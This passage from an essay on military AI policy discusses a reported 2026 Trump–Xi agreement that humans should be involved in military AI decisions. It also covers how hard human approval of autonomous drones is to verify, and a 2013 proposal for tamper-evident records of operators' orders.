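On 20 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were removing the word "protocol" from their draft, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders had met in Shenzhen the day before. Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

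China's account is compatible with Bessent's but more general. Xinhua reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for human control of AI in general, not specifically of weapons. Xi and Biden had reached a firmer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported that agreement in almost the same words.

The word "involved" is also weak. A commander who sends out a hundred drones and lets them choose their targets is involved in the decision, and so is an officer who approves a computer's suggestion after two seconds. On that reading, neither country would have to change anything, and Hegseth's strategy could go ahead as written. A stricter version would require a person to approve each target, or at least to be able to stop each attack.

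A strict requirement for human approval would be difficult to verify. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update. Autonomous drones therefore belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control.

Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each time a weapon attacked, its control station would record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered, and when. A computer would generate a short code from the record, and the code would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The army would keep the record secret and give only the code to an outside body. If another state complained about an attack, the army could release that one record, and inspectors could confirm that it was the original.

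This would reveal far less than a search of a military base, so it partly avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But it would cover only the weapons that a state declared, and a state could refuse to release an embarrassing record. It would also work badly when jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, which is when autonomy is most attractive. Armies at war would be reluctant to accept a rule requiring an operator's order to attack, because they would have to call off the attack whenever the link failed.
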